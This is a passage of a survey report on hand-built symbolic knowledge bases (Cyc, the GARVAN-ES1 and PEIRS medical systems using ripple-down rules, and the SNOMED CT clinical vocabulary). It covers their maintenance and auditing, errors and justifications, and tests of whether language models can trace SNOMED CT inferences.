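Others judged the project more kindly. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, complained that many people who know about Cyc write it off as a failure, and praised Lenat as the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use it. He thought it mainly showed that representing the world takes more than logic. Both were praising the attempt, which doesn't contradict Liu about the result.

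In a Hacker News discussion of *Obituary for Cyc*, one commenter defended the idea of explicit contexts, which Cyc calls microtheories, despite never having thought Cyc was going anywhere useful. The commenter recalled that early chatbots had suggested adding rocks to a salad to make it crunchy, apparently because they mixed jokes with recipes. A system with microtheories could keep the two apart, as Cyc does with vampire stories and medicine.

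Liu measured Cyc mainly against Lenat's goal of general intelligence. Most of Liu's evidence doesn't show whether Cyc was easy to read and change, because a knowledge base could have those qualities and still miss that goal. The labour figures are relevant, since after thirty years Cycorp still depended on trained specialists to write the assertions.

### The case for Cyc as a model of trustworthy AI

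In the summer of 2023, before his death on 31 August, Lenat published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The paper lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy system needs, beginning with explanation. Such a system should be able to set out the reasoning behind any answer it gives. A user who keeps asking why should reach more and more basic knowledge, and eventually statements that the system takes as given, along with their sources.

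They argued that Cyc could do this because it derives its answers from explicit assertions, and that the large language models of the time, the neural networks behind chatbots, could not do it reliably. They proposed combining the two rather than replacing language models with Cyc. For example, Cyc could be used to check a language model's output, and the language model could be used to suggest new assertions for Cyc.

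Companies had already tried to sell Cyc on this basis. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a firm called Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor would type a request in ordinary English, such as one for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation. Lucid promised that the program would find them and give a clear chain of reasoning for each choice.

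Lenat and Marcus were right that Cyc's explanations differ from a language model's. Cyc lists assertions its engine used to reach the answer, while a language model generates more text, which may not match the computation behind its answer. MYCIN's traces had the same advantage, but Cyc can also justify a rule if its builders have entered the reasons as assertions.

Their paper made an argument, though, and did not test Cyc. In Halo, independent experts graded Cyc's arguments and found the steps correct but too long and badly focused to be much use. They also gave the program only 37 per cent for correctness, so it could show its reasoning but was not reliable.

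### Cyc after Lenat, and what outsiders can inspect

Cycorp continued after its founder, Lenat, died. In April 2025 Liu described it as a small technology company with unusually stable finances, and said all its income had come from commercial work since 2016. Before 2010, about half its money probably came from the military and intelligence agencies. In 2016 Lenat called Cyc more or less done, meaning that most of what remained to be added concerned particular fields, such as finance or cancer medicine.

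Some of Cyc's former developers have since helped propose a successor. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues wrote that the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose knowledge resource like Cyc "still persists in AI". The group includes Michael Witbrock and Blake Shepard, who had worked on Cycorp's entry for Halo, and Vinay Chaudhri, who had been on the winning team.

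Outsiders have less access to Cyc than they had twenty years ago, and access was never easy to get. Goetz and Sandvik (1994) discussed the conditions for getting a copy on an internet forum. Cyc was free, but users had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and its owners would not give it to anyone whose security they thought inadequate. Goetz had asked for a copy seven months earlier, but the forms never arrived.

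Cycorp later divided the knowledge base into a public part, a larger part for its partners on DARPA contracts, and a small part that it kept within the company. The public part, OpenCyc, lagged the full version by about two years or more. Its last release was in 2012, and Cycorp stopped distributing it in 2017, saying that people were mistaking the fragment for Cyc itself. ResearchCyc ended in about 2019. Between 2014 and 2016, the company took most of its manuals and tutorials off the web.

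This secrecy weakens the case against Cyc as well as the case for it. Conesa and colleagues could study only the version that researchers received, and Cycorp may have kept the full one tidier. Liu's finding that common sense gave Cyc no commercial advantage rests partly on a lack of published evidence, but a company with confidential contracts would be expected to publish little. Still, Cycorp had good reason to publish a success, and in forty years it released little that others could check.

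The missing access matters more for the claim about trustworthy AI. An outside examiner given one of Cyc's proofs could read every step, but checking whether the engine had stopped before reaching an exception would require searching the rest of the knowledge base, most of which Cycorp has never opened.

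## GARVAN-ES1 and PEIRS: medical rules that experts maintained themselves

Few outsiders could follow how Cyc changed, but the maintainers of GARVAN-ES1, a far smaller system at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, published what happened to its rules. The system read the results of thyroid blood tests and added a comment to the report to help the patient's general practitioner. It went into routine use in 1984 and interpreted about 6,000 reports a year. According to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), Buchanan counted it among the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, which MYCIN never did.

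### Five years of corrections

The system grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses. Gaines and Compton write in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it had by then become difficult to maintain, and that its developers could add only about two rules a day. According to widely repeated figures, experts accepted 96 per cent of its comments at the start and 99.7 per cent about four years later, while the rule base roughly doubled. If those figures are right, about half the rules were added to correct fewer than one report in 25.

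Menzies (1996), in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, wrote that rules which began as simple, separate pieces of knowledge became "very complicated and confusing". His example was a published rule that its maintainers had been amending for three years. Similar rules appear in *Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), a file that does not name GARVAN-ES1 but uses the same abbreviations and numbered diagnoses. Rule 21200 in the file comments that a patient is taking too much thyroxine, a replacement hormone. Put into English as far as possible, it requires all of these:

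1. At least one of three descriptions fits:
   - `ethy_utsh` is true, the patient takes thyroxine, and the test is not for screening.
   - `ht3t4_utsh` is true and the patient takes thyroxine.
   - `hithy`, `vhthy` or `borthy` is true, the hormone T3 is high or borderline high, and the patient takes thyroxine.
2. Total thyroxine is clearly high, and so is at least one of two measures of the free hormone.
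3. TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is low or undetectable.

The rule contains 19 tests, and other rules define its five abbreviations. One of those rules sets `ht3t4_utsh` to true when T3 is high, `hithy` is true, and TSH is low or undetectable. Any patient who fits the description containing `ht3t4_utsh` therefore also fits the one below it. A maintainer could delete the upper description without changing any comments, but couldn't tell that from Rule 21200 alone.

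At least five rules in the file carry the note "possibly wrong see ken". Another rule has an alternative condition that requires one measurement to be both missing and normal, presumably because somebody typed the wrong name. This error does no harm, because the preceding rule covers the cases that the condition should have caught. Menzies cites a survey by Preece and Shinghal, which found that five expert systems in use also contained many logical faults. The systems kept working, apparently because everyday cases never triggered the faulty parts.

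Maintenance of GARVAN-ES1 never reached a natural end. Menzies took this as evidence that expert knowledge is never complete, since the laboratory equipment did not change during the project. However, the cases changed over time. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 of them, from late 1979 to early 1990, into eight consecutive blocks and had a program derive rules from each. The rules from the earliest block gave the wrong diagnosis for 4.3 per cent of the next block and 12.3 per cent of the last. Gaines and Compton linked a sharp rise in errors in 1984 to new hospital procedures. Some of the maintenance may therefore have been a response to changes at the hospital rather than to gaps in what the experts had already provided.

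### Why a correct rule misfires

Compton and Jansen traced the trouble to the way experts give reasons. They concluded from GARVAN-ES1 that experts justify why a decision is correct and never report how they reached it. The justification varies with the situation and is accurate and adequate in that situation, but problems begin when a knowledge engineer makes it a general rule.

Richards illustrates the point with an expert who has to tell a frog from a leopard and says that the frog is a frog because it croaks. An engineer writes the rule *if the animal croaks, it is a frog*, which fails when the animal is a toad. The expert had held nothing back, and croaking was a good reason to choose frog over leopard, but the engineer's rule leaves out the comparison with the leopard. XCON's experts, who kept assuring McDermott that they had told him everything, may have been in the same position.

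Menzies describes an experiment by Shaw that supports this view. Geologists wrote knowledge bases on the same subject and reviewed them twelve weeks later. One understood three-fifths of her own, and one agreed with 8.3 per cent of a colleague's. However, Marques and colleagues built nine applications with a set of reusable components in 1 to 17 days each, compared with 63 to 250 days without them, which suggests that some knowledge can be reused. Menzies objected that they had not controlled properly for what each project produced. Their components were also general methods, such as scheduling and classifying, whereas Compton and Jansen's claim was about an expert's reasons for a judgement, which may still be hard to reuse.

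### Ripple-down rules

Their remedy was to keep each justification attached to the situation that prompted it. In ripple-down rules, this works as follows:

1. The rule base starts with a default rule that always applies, such as "no thyroid disorder".
2. Each rule can have two links to further rules. The engine follows one link if the rule's conditions hold and the other if they fail.
3. When the engine runs out of links, it gives the conclusion of the last rule whose conditions held.
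4. If the expert rejects that conclusion, the program adds a new rule at the point where the engine stopped, and stores the case that prompted it.
5. The expert chooses the new rule's conditions from the features that separate this case from the case stored with the rule that erred.

Gaines and Compton illustrate the method with patients from a reconstruction of GARVAN-ES1. They identify most diagnoses only by number, but diagnosis 32 is the sick euthyroid state, in which an illness elsewhere in the body disturbs the hormone levels of someone with a healthy thyroid. Rule 2 gives this diagnosis if T3 and FTI (an estimate of free thyroxine) are both low, as they are for all four patients here.

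| | Case 2 | Case 25 | Case 41 | Case 79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSH | Normal | High | High | Missing |
| Ill with something else | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Record indicates hypothyroidism | No | No | No | Yes |
| Correct diagnosis | 32 | 11 | 15 | 14 |

Case 2 is stored with Rule 2. When Case 25 arrives, Rule 2 gives diagnosis 32, but the expert wants diagnosis 11. TSH was normal in Case 2 and is high in Case 25, so the new rule, Rule 25, gives diagnosis 11 if TSH is high. The engine will test Rule 25 only when Rule 2 has succeeded.

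Case 41 satisfies both rules and gets diagnosis 11, when it should get 15. The expert compares it with Case 25. Unlike the patient in Case 25, the patient in Case 41 is ill, is not marked as being of ovulating age, and has a TSH level only just above normal. Any of these differences could be used to separate the two cases, and the expert picks the illness. Rule 41 becomes an exception to Rule 25.

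Case 79 has no TSH result, so Rule 25 fails and the engine falls back on Rule 2's diagnosis of 32. The expert wants 14. The program attaches Rule 79 to the link that the engine follows when Rule 25 fails, and the comparison is now with Case 2. The expert chooses the missing TSH and the hypothyroidism, then adds the illness. The patient in Case 2 was ill too, so this last condition makes the rule narrower without helping to separate the two cases. The rules now look like this:

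- Rule 2: T3 and FTI are low → diagnosis 32, except
  - Rule 25: TSH is high → diagnosis 11, except
    - Rule 41: the patient is ill → diagnosis 15
  - Rule 79, if Rule 25 fails: TSH is missing, the record indicates hypothyroidism, and the patient is ill → diagnosis 14

Rule 41 can change only diagnoses that Rule 25 would otherwise have given. The parcel depot's rules had no such limit, and when the manager tightened the rule for air freight, the change put a battery on a plane.

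Within that limit, a correction can still introduce an error. The comparison keeps the diagnosis for Case 25 unchanged, but Rule 25 may by then have given other patients correct diagnoses. If one of them was also ill, Rule 41 would change that patient's correct diagnosis, and nobody would find out unless the program had kept the case and checked it.

Rule 41 is also almost meaningless by itself, since most ill people do not have diagnosis 15. A reader needs the rules above it to learn that it concerns patients with low T3, low FTI and high TSH. Davis and King had warned about rules whose meaning depends on their position, but here the links record the position explicitly. The program can list every condition on the path, so its explanation of one diagnosis stays short and complete.

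### PEIRS and the systems sold after it

The reconstruction reduced GARVAN-ES1 to about 550 simpler rules, and Gaines and Compton put the new rate of work at ten rules an hour. Comparing this with two rules a day somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the builders of the second version had years of experience with the same problem and a large archive of cases.

PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, was the first system to use ripple-down rules in routine work. It commented on several kinds of chemical pathology report, including thyroid tests and blood gas measurements. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of his ordinary duties and needed no programming skills, whereas MYCIN, XCON and Cyc had needed trained engineers for this work. The rule base grew to more than 950 rules in nine months, or about 25 a week.

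According to Menzies, the users of PEIRS budgeted permanently for maintenance because they expected an expert to review its diagnoses and change some rules every day. *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a list of medical programs, marks PEIRS as decommissioned. In *Beyond Black-Box AI*, Kang, Yang and colleagues (2025) still present it as a model for interpretable medical AI. One of them, Byeong Ho Kang, has worked on ripple-down rules since the 1990s.

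The method remained in use after PEIRS. Pacific Knowledge Systems, a Sydney company, sells it to pathology laboratories in a product called LabWizard. In *Ripple Down Rules*, Compton describes a laboratory whose pathologists had written more than 16,000 rules as a minor extension of their normal work. Richards reports an average of about a minute per rule, even in rule bases with thousands of rules. At that rate, 16,000 rules would take about 267 hours, or less than seven working weeks. She also reports estimates that 14 laboratories had built about 100 knowledge bases and processed some 30 million patient reports.

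These later figures come largely from people with a stake in the product. Richards took the time per rule from a 2006 paper by Compton, Glenn Edwards and others. *Promise versus practice of expert systems* (Skjei, 2000) quotes Edwards, who had led the work on PEIRS, as the company's chief executive. Compton's *Publications* includes a 2003 patent entry in the company's name, with Compton and Edwards among the inventors.

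Richards mentions an independent survey that confirmed the comments were valuable to general practitioners. She also notes that laboratories kept extending their rule bases after the company began charging for each use, which they probably would not have done if the comments were useless. Neither fact shows how often the comments were wrong. On the thyroid archive, however, hand-written ripple-down rules gave the wrong diagnosis for 2.8 per cent of 1,514 test cases. A standard learning program called ID3 did about as well, with 2.7 per cent.

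### A long tree of exceptions

In the pure form of ripple-down rules, nobody edits or deletes a rule, whereas XCON's maintainers changed about half of theirs every year. Experts correct a rule by adding another beneath it, so every superseded judgement stays in the rule base. An expert making a correction sees one path through the rules and a few stored cases. They have no reason to read the rest, and with 16,000 rules, probably nobody does.

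This makes some changes harder. Suppose a new drug lowers TSH in patients with healthy thyroids. That fact matters in every branch that tests TSH, but the expert would normally add it to one branch at a time, after that branch produced a wrong comment. Branches not yet corrected would continue to produce wrong comments for patients taking the drug.

Since the method relies on experts noticing mistakes, Edwards looked for ways to direct their attention. One program recorded which values had occurred with each diagnosis and warned the pathologist when a new case fell outside them. It was meant to reduce brittleness, but it needed extra knowledge to avoid pointless queries, such as one about ovulation in a man. A second program counted how often each rule had fired and how often the pathologist had accepted the result. Users could then judge a rule by its record without working out everything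 it depended on.

Gaines and Compton measured how much larger the hand-built tree was than necessary. Their induction program, Induct, derived ripple-down rules from the same 9,514 thyroid cases the developers had used in the reconstruction.

| | Rules | Conditions in total | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 550 | 731 | 1.3 |
| Derived by Induct | 174 | 478 | 2.7 |

Induct needed 68 per cent fewer rules and 35 per cent fewer conditions than the experts' rule base to reproduce every diagnosis. The gap in conditions is the fairer measure, because experts tended to add the smallest distinction that would fix the case in front of them. Repetition accounts for only part of the excess, because Induct could analyse all the cases at once, while the expert responded to one mistake at a time. Exceptions can make a rule base smaller. For a textbook problem about prescribing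 contact lenses, five ripple-down rules with eight conditions replaced nine ordinary rules with 25.

Repetition in PEIRS had a more specific cause, because the system could reach only one conclusion per case. When a report needed two comments, the pathologist had to add a rule for that combination, and so had to enter the same knowledge repeatedly. The builders of PEIRS said this duplication was the only obstacle to covering other common groups of tests.

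A later version of the method follows every branch whose conditions hold, and can give several conclusions. It reduces the number of combined rules but introduces another kind of repetition. In one of Richards' examples, one rule identifies frogs by their croak and another by their diet of flies. A toad satisfies both, so the expert has to write the same exception twice. Richards cites studies in which two or three corrections were usually enough. Commercial versions can automatically copy an exception to every rule that gives the same wrong conclusion, which saves the expert's time but leaves all the copies in the tree.

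Researchers have tried to compress these trees. Compton published preliminary experiments on automatic compression with Suryanto and Richards in 1999, and later work with Suryanto on a program that would invent intermediate concepts so that experts had less to enter. Gaines and Compton suggested running Induct on a mature rule base and then maintaining the smaller tree by hand in the usual way. But Induct picks conditions by a statistical test, so no expert would remember choosing them. It also works with a fixed set of attributes, whereas the experts at St Vincent's Hospital had invented new ones as they wrote rules.

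Beydoun and Hoffmann tried another approach, in which an expert defines a concept once, in its own small tree, and uses it as a condition in other trees. This removes repetition and gives readers named concepts instead of scattered exceptions. But changing one definition can alter the conclusions of every tree that uses it. They acknowledged that this made the whole knowledge base hard to keep consistent, a problem that ripple-down rules had avoided by keeping each correction separate.

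## SNOMED CT: a hand-built medical vocabulary still in use

SNOMED CT depends on shared definitions of the kind Beydoun and Hoffmann tried. It defines a medical concept once and then uses that concept in the definitions of others, and it does this for hundreds of thousands of concepts.

SNOMED CT is a vocabulary for health records. Every disease, procedure and body part in it has its own code, so software can find all the patients with a condition even if their doctors used different words for it. SNOMED International (2025), the organisation that maintains it, describes it as a common language for indexing, storing, retrieving and combining clinical data. According to *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, the largest network for research on health records has adopted SNOMED CT as its standard for diagnoses.

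*Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy* traces SNOMED CT to a list of pathology terms that the College of American Pathologists published in 1965, before MYCIN existed. The first version of SNOMED CT followed in 2002, after a merger with another vocabulary. In *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*, Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026) report that by December 2025 the International Edition had more than 378,000 concepts, 1.39 million names and other descriptions for them, and 1.33 million relationships between them. They also report that health services in over 80 countries use SNOMED CT.

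SNOMED International now releases a new version every month. The National Library of Medicine (2026) still publishes the United States edition twice a year, and its September 2026 release added 286 concepts of its own.

### Definitions and the classifier

SNOMED CT defines its concepts in a description logic, a restricted form of logic for defining categories. A program called a classifier then works out which concepts are kinds of other concepts. The links people write are called stated relationships, and the ones the classifier adds are called inferred relationships.

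*Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (2025) prints one of the definitions:

DisorderOfEndocrineSystem ≡ Disease ⊓ ∃FindingSite.StructureOfEndocrineSystem

The sign ≡ means "is the same as", ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "has at least one". In English, a disorder of the endocrine system is a disease with a finding site in the endocrine system, the glands that release hormones. Suppose an author also states that diabetes mellitus is a disorder of glucose metabolism with a finding site in the endocrine system, and that disorders of glucose metabolism are diseases. The classifier can then reason as follows:

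1. Diabetes is a disorder of glucose metabolism, so it is a disease.
2. Diabetes has a finding site in the endocrine system.
3. Any disease with a finding site there is a disorder of the endocrine system, so diabetes is one.

Diabetes now has a second parent that nobody wrote down, and a search for patients with endocrine disorders will include people with diabetes.

The last step works because the definition of an endocrine disorder applies in both directions. Every such disorder meets the conditions, and anything that meets them is such a disorder. SNOMED CT calls concepts like this "defined". The statement about diabetes applies in only one direction, which makes diabetes "primitive". The classifier can place diabetes under other concepts, but it cannot classify a newly described disease as a kind of diabetes unless an author says so.

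The order of the definitions doesn't affect the result, unlike the order of the parcel depot's rules. The classifier also finds every link that follows from the definitions. Cyc's builders had to accept an engine that could miss conclusions because their language was more expressive.

### How a lost finger became a lost hand

In the January 2005 release, anyone who had lost a finger had also, according to the classifier, lost a hand. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging SNOMED CT Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, reproduced the error with a small set of definitions. Four of them are enough:

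- **A.** An amputation of the finger is an amputation whose site is a finger structure.
- **B.** An amputation of the hand is an amputation whose site is a hand structure.
- **C.** Every finger structure is a proper part of the hand.
- **D.** Every proper part of the hand is a hand structure.

C and D imply that every finger structure is also a hand structure. An amputation of the finger has a finger structure as its site (A), so that site is also a hand structure. The amputation is therefore also an amputation of the hand (B).

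The trouble comes from the word "structure". SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model* explains that the vocabulary represents a body part with three concepts. For the hand, "entire hand" means the whole hand, "hand part" means any proper part of it, and "hand structure" covers both. The basic description logic behind SNOMED CT could not express that a part of a part is also a part of the whole. The three concepts work around this limit by turning "part of" into "kind of", which the classifier can follow from finger to hand to arm.

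If "injury" replaces "amputation" in A and B, the same reasoning correctly shows that an injury to the finger is an injury to the hand. Amputations needed the "entire" concepts instead. An entire finger is a hand structure but not an entire hand, so the false link would disappear.

A surgeon reading A or B would probably see nothing wrong, and C and D are true. Readers can spot the mistake only if they combine the statements or know exactly what "structure" covers. Héja, Surján and Varga (2008), in *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*, wrote that one of the vocabulary's most important errors was mixing "kind of" with other relations, mostly "part of".

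### Finding the statements responsible

A justification is a set of statements from which a conclusion follows, but from which it would no longer follow if any one statement were removed. Statements A to D are a justification for the link between the two amputations. The 2005 release itself described locations in a more complicated way, and there the justification had six statements out of 379,704.

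Baader and Suntisrivaraporn tried three ways of finding it automatically. One program removed a single statement at a time and checked whether the conclusion still followed, but it had not finished after 24 hours. Another took 26 minutes. It repeatedly split the statements in half, discarding one half when the other was enough to produce the conclusion. When neither was enough, it searched each half while keeping the other available.

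The fastest method first reduced the number of statements to search. It collected the statements that define "amputation of finger", then those that define the concepts in those statements, and so on. This took 0.04 seconds and left 57 statements. Searching these by halves took another half second.

They then applied the fast method to a sample of the more than five million links that followed from the release. Of the justifications they computed, 78 per cent contained ten statements or fewer.

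| Type of concept | Average statements in a justification | Largest | Links with only one justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical findings | 9.0 | 34 | 63% |
| Procedures | 8.7 | 36 | 66% |
| Body structures | 5.5 | 18 | 64% |

A maintainer who wants to know where a link came from can therefore usually read about ten statements instead of 380,000. Correcting a wrong link is harder. More than a third of these links had at least two justifications, so fixing a faulty statement in one may leave the link supported by another. The program also cannot identify which statement in a justification is false. Deleting C would stop the classifier from classifying finger amputations as hand amputations, but it would also stop it from recognising finger injuries as hand injuries. A maintainer needs medical knowledge to decide to change A and B instead.

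*Enumerating Justifications using Resolution* describes a later program that computed every justification for every inferred link between SNOMED CT's concepts.

### Whether people can follow a justification

These figures measure how much a maintainer has to read, not whether the maintainer will understand it. In *The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications*, Matthew Horridge and colleagues proposed a way to predict how hard a justification is to understand and tested it on people who use OWL. OWL is the standard language for writing ontologies, and SNOMED International uses it to distribute its definitions. Their measure reflects both the number and the kinds of statements in a justification.

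An invented example shows why the number alone is a poor guide:

- A low-risk patient is the same thing as something whose allergies are all mild.
- Every low-risk patient is a patient.
- Anything that has an allergy is a patient.
- No bed is a patient.

Together, these four statements imply that there are no beds. A bed without allergies has no allergy that isn't mild, so by the first statement it is a low-risk patient, and therefore a patient. A bed with an allergy would be a patient too. Either way, the bed contradicts the last statement. A reader who knows what every word means could easily miss this problem, yet have no difficulty following a chain of ten statements of the form "surgeons are doctors, doctors are people".

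People who write SNOMED CT definitions can't make this mistake, because its logic has no "all" or "not". They can say that a disease has some finding site in the endocrine system, but not that all its finding sites are there. This restriction also keeps the classifier fast, because its running time grows only moderately as the vocabulary grows.

But a logic without "not" can never produce a contradiction. AT&T's PROSE could detect that an order needed seven circuit packs in five slots, but SNOMED CT's classifier could not detect the error when it placed finger amputations under hand amputations, because its logic had no way to state that the two exclude each other. The error stayed in the hierarchy until a person noticed it.

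In *Why Do It the Hard Way?*, Rector and Brandt (2008) argued for a more expressive logic, on the grounds that faster computers and better tools had removed many of the reasons for the original restrictions. More recently, Hausam Consulting's *Still Searching for the Holy Grail of SNOMED CT Classification?* returned to the idea. A richer logic would let the classifier catch more mistakes, but would also allow justifications like the one about beds. A smaller extension might be a better compromise. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn pointed out that their slightly richer logic can state directly that a part of a part is a part of the whole. Authors would then not need the three concepts for each body part, and the finger error would not arise.

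### What auditors found

Alan Rector also examined the hierarchy for two practical projects, in *Getting the foot out of the pelvis* (Rector, Brandt and Schneider, 2011). The three researchers began with a published list of concepts that doctors commonly record as patients' problems, and found serious faults in some of the most familiar ones. The hierarchy did not classify myocardial infarction (a heart attack) as ischaemic heart disease, which is disease from a poor blood supply to the heart. It treated diabetes as a disease of the abdomen and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen as well.

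Mistakes like these change search results. A researcher who looked for all patients with ischaemic heart disease and relied on the hierarchy to include the specific kinds would have missed patients whose records listed only "myocardial infarction". Rector and colleagues concluded that their own applications could not rely on the hierarchies without significant changes.

Most of the faults were systematic, meaning one bad statement or pattern had produced many wrong links. The team needed a classifier to find the source. They changed the statement they suspected, ran the classifier again, and checked that the intended links changed and no others did. This is a good way to predict the effect of an edit, because nobody has to work it out by reading. The maintainer can make the change on a copy and compare the two hierarchies. Someone still has to judge whether each changed link is right, and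 an edit to a concept near the top could change thousands.

The work took less than three person-months with poorly integrated tools. Rector and colleagues thought a small team could check the whole problem list thoroughly in under two years. Their study looked opportunistically at concepts that mattered to two projects, so it does not give an error rate for SNOMED CT as a whole.

Lee and colleagues give a rate of problems for a very small part of the vocabulary. One of them examined 58 concepts for computed tomography (CT) scans that Canada had added to its own edition, and found at least one potential problem in 38 (66 per cent). Many of the problems were minor, such as missing details in 27 descriptions. But 28 concepts had the wrong status, typically because they were fully defined but still marked as primitive. This stops the classifier from placing more specific scans under them.

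Another concept covers a scan of the chest, abdomen, pelvis and neck with contrast, a substance that makes tissues show up better. Contrast is in the concept's name but missing from three of its four groups of relationships. One of its parents is the general concept for a scan of the abdomen, pelvis and spine, although SNOMED CT also has a concept for that scan with contrast. A search for the more specific concept could therefore miss a patient whose record uses this one. Someone who reads only the concept's name has no reason to suspect this.

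The 66 per cent rate comes from one auditor's review of one country's new additions, so it is weak evidence about the International Edition. Classifying the mistakes was also hard. When all three researchers independently sorted ten of the problems, they agreed on six.

### Language models as readers of SNOMED CT

Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, tested whether language models could trace conclusions in SNOMED CT. For each of 350 inferred links, they gave the models a justification mixed with an equal number of irrelevant statements. The models had to pick out the relevant statements, cut each down to the part that mattered, and derive the link step by step. In the amputation example, this would mean choosing A to D and combining them. A program checked the logic of every step.

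OpenAI's o4-mini did best of the eight models. Given an example and a list of inference rules, it produced a completely correct derivation for about 78 per cent of the links, counting answers in the wrong format as failures. The openly available Qwen3-32B managed about 53 per cent, and none of the other six exceeded about 11 per cent. Even the two best models had difficulty with links whose derivations required more than following a chain of parents upward.

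Yang and colleagues then gave o4-mini more irrelevant statements, this time without the example or the list of rules.

| Irrelevant statements for each relevant one | Answers in the required format | Correct derivations among those | Correct derivations overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 80% | 74% |
| 5 | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 10 | 78% | 64% | 50% |
| 20 | 62% | 56% | 35% |

A ratio of twenty to one is still very far from the real situation, where a handful of relevant statements sit among more than 350,000. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. But a language model is hardly needed for the search, since Baader and Suntisrivaraporn's program could extract an exact justification in about a second on average.

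A language model might be more useful for explaining a justification once another program has found it. However, Yang and colleagues could automatically check derivations only when they were in formal logic, not when they were in English. Like the hand-written explanations in Project Halo, a language model's English explanation might not match the reasoning behind the answer, and a program could check it only if the model also supplied the logical steps. When the statements were translated into English, o4-mini picked out the relevant ones slightly less well, which suggests that the notation was not what made the task hard.

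Other researchers use language models to fill gaps in ontologies. *NeurOWL* (2026) describes a method for finding links that should hold but that the written statements are too incomplete to prove. The program gives the model a list of possible intermediate concepts and asks whether each one connects the two ends. The model answers only yes or no and may use its own knowledge. This helps maintainers by splitting the link into two smaller claims to check, but it gives them no reason to believe either one. If authors added many links this way, justifications would more often end at a statement with no recorded reason behind it.

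### Sixty years of upkeep

SNOMED CT's maintainers add concepts, revise existing ones and retire those that have become unsuitable. They correct most inconsistencies by revising concepts that stay in use, so the record of retired concepts shows only part of their work. A retired concept stays in the files, usually with the reason for its retirement. Lee and colleagues counted the reasons recorded in the December 2025 edition.

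| Reason | Concepts retired |
|---|---|
| Duplicate of another concept | 38,888 |
| Ambiguous | 32,800 |
| Moved elsewhere | 22,433 |
| Against current editorial policy | 15,807 |
| Outdated | 9,041 |
| Technical error | 2,545 |
| Meaning unknown | 415 |
| Other | 21,880 |

The total is nearly 144,000, and half of these were duplicates or ambiguous. The current vocabulary is about the same size as the 2005 release, which had 379,691 concepts, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of entry. SNOMED CT's editors can withdraw a bad concept from use and still keep a record of it, whereas ripple-down rules keep every superseded judgement in use.

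This takes a permanent organisation. According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT June 2026 International Edition* (2026), the changes come from users' requests, quality projects, and collaborations with specialist groups such as Orphanet, which catalogues rare diseases. Even small technical changes go through consultation. *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) raised the limit on description length above 255 characters, but SNOMED International held back the first longer descriptions until a later release to give users time to prepare.

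Before each release, the organisation can run more than 200 automatic checks. They mainly test whether the files follow the format and rules, so they would catch a malformed definition more readily than a false one. The statements about fingers and hands, for example, were well formed. Rector and colleagues recommended adding a test for every error already found and running these tests after each major set of changes. One test could check that SNOMED CT still doesn't classify amputation of a finger as amputation of the hand.

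They also thought the work required people who understand both medicine and description logic. PEIRS let a pathologist write rules without needing programming skills, but each of his rules affected only one branch. An author who edits a widely used SNOMED CT concept needs to know how the classifier will handle the change.

SNOMED CT also has a much easier job than MYCIN or Cyc. A doctor chooses a code, usually by its name, and the software stores it without having to diagnose anyone or answer open questions. In 2011 the hierarchy had heart attack in the wrong place, but a doctor's record of one was still correct, and the mistake mattered only to people who searched by category. Much of SNOMED CT's value lies in having one agreed code for each thing, so health services can keep using it while its editors correct the links.

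## What the record is taken to show about future symbolic AI

SNOMED CT is still in use sixty years after its first list of terms, while Cyc never came close to what Lenat promised, so people can cite hand-built knowledge bases to support very different views about AI. Their disagreement matters to anyone deciding what to build next. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted by a training program and mean little to a reader. Would people better understand a future system built partly or wholly from readable symbols?

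### Lipton on size

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016), a computer scientist then at the University of California, San Diego, questioned the common belief that some kinds of model are interpretable and neural networks are not. He began with a strict test, under which a person understands a model if they can work through every calculation from its inputs to its prediction in a reasonable time. People disagree about how long is reasonable, but human capacity is so limited that their answers differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Any kind of model can grow too large to pass this test. Lipton concluded that rules and decision trees (branching series of checks) are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules could be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

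Researchers who favour rules often accept that large sets of rules are hard to understand. *Discovering predictive rule lists with CLASSY*, which describes a program that learns rules from data, counts a rule list as interpretable only "as long as the number of rules is reasonably small".

Lipton also noticed that a model's total size can grow much faster than the work needed to follow one prediction. A decision tree with twenty yes-or-no questions on every path can have more than a million endpoints, but checking one case means following only twenty questions. The knowledge bases in this report were much the same. A typical link in SNOMED CT depended on about ten statements out of 380,000, and a pathologist correcting one of 16,000 ripple-down rules saw a single path. Size made it far harder to predict the effects of an edit than to follow a single case, since an edit can affect every case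 that reaches the edited entry.

Lipton also considered a weaker test, in which each part of a model has a meaning of its own. Rules seem to pass this test easily, though he warned that a part's meaning can depend on what else is in the model. In a simple statistical model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Heckerman and Horvitz had found the same fault in MYCIN's certainty factors thirty years earlier.

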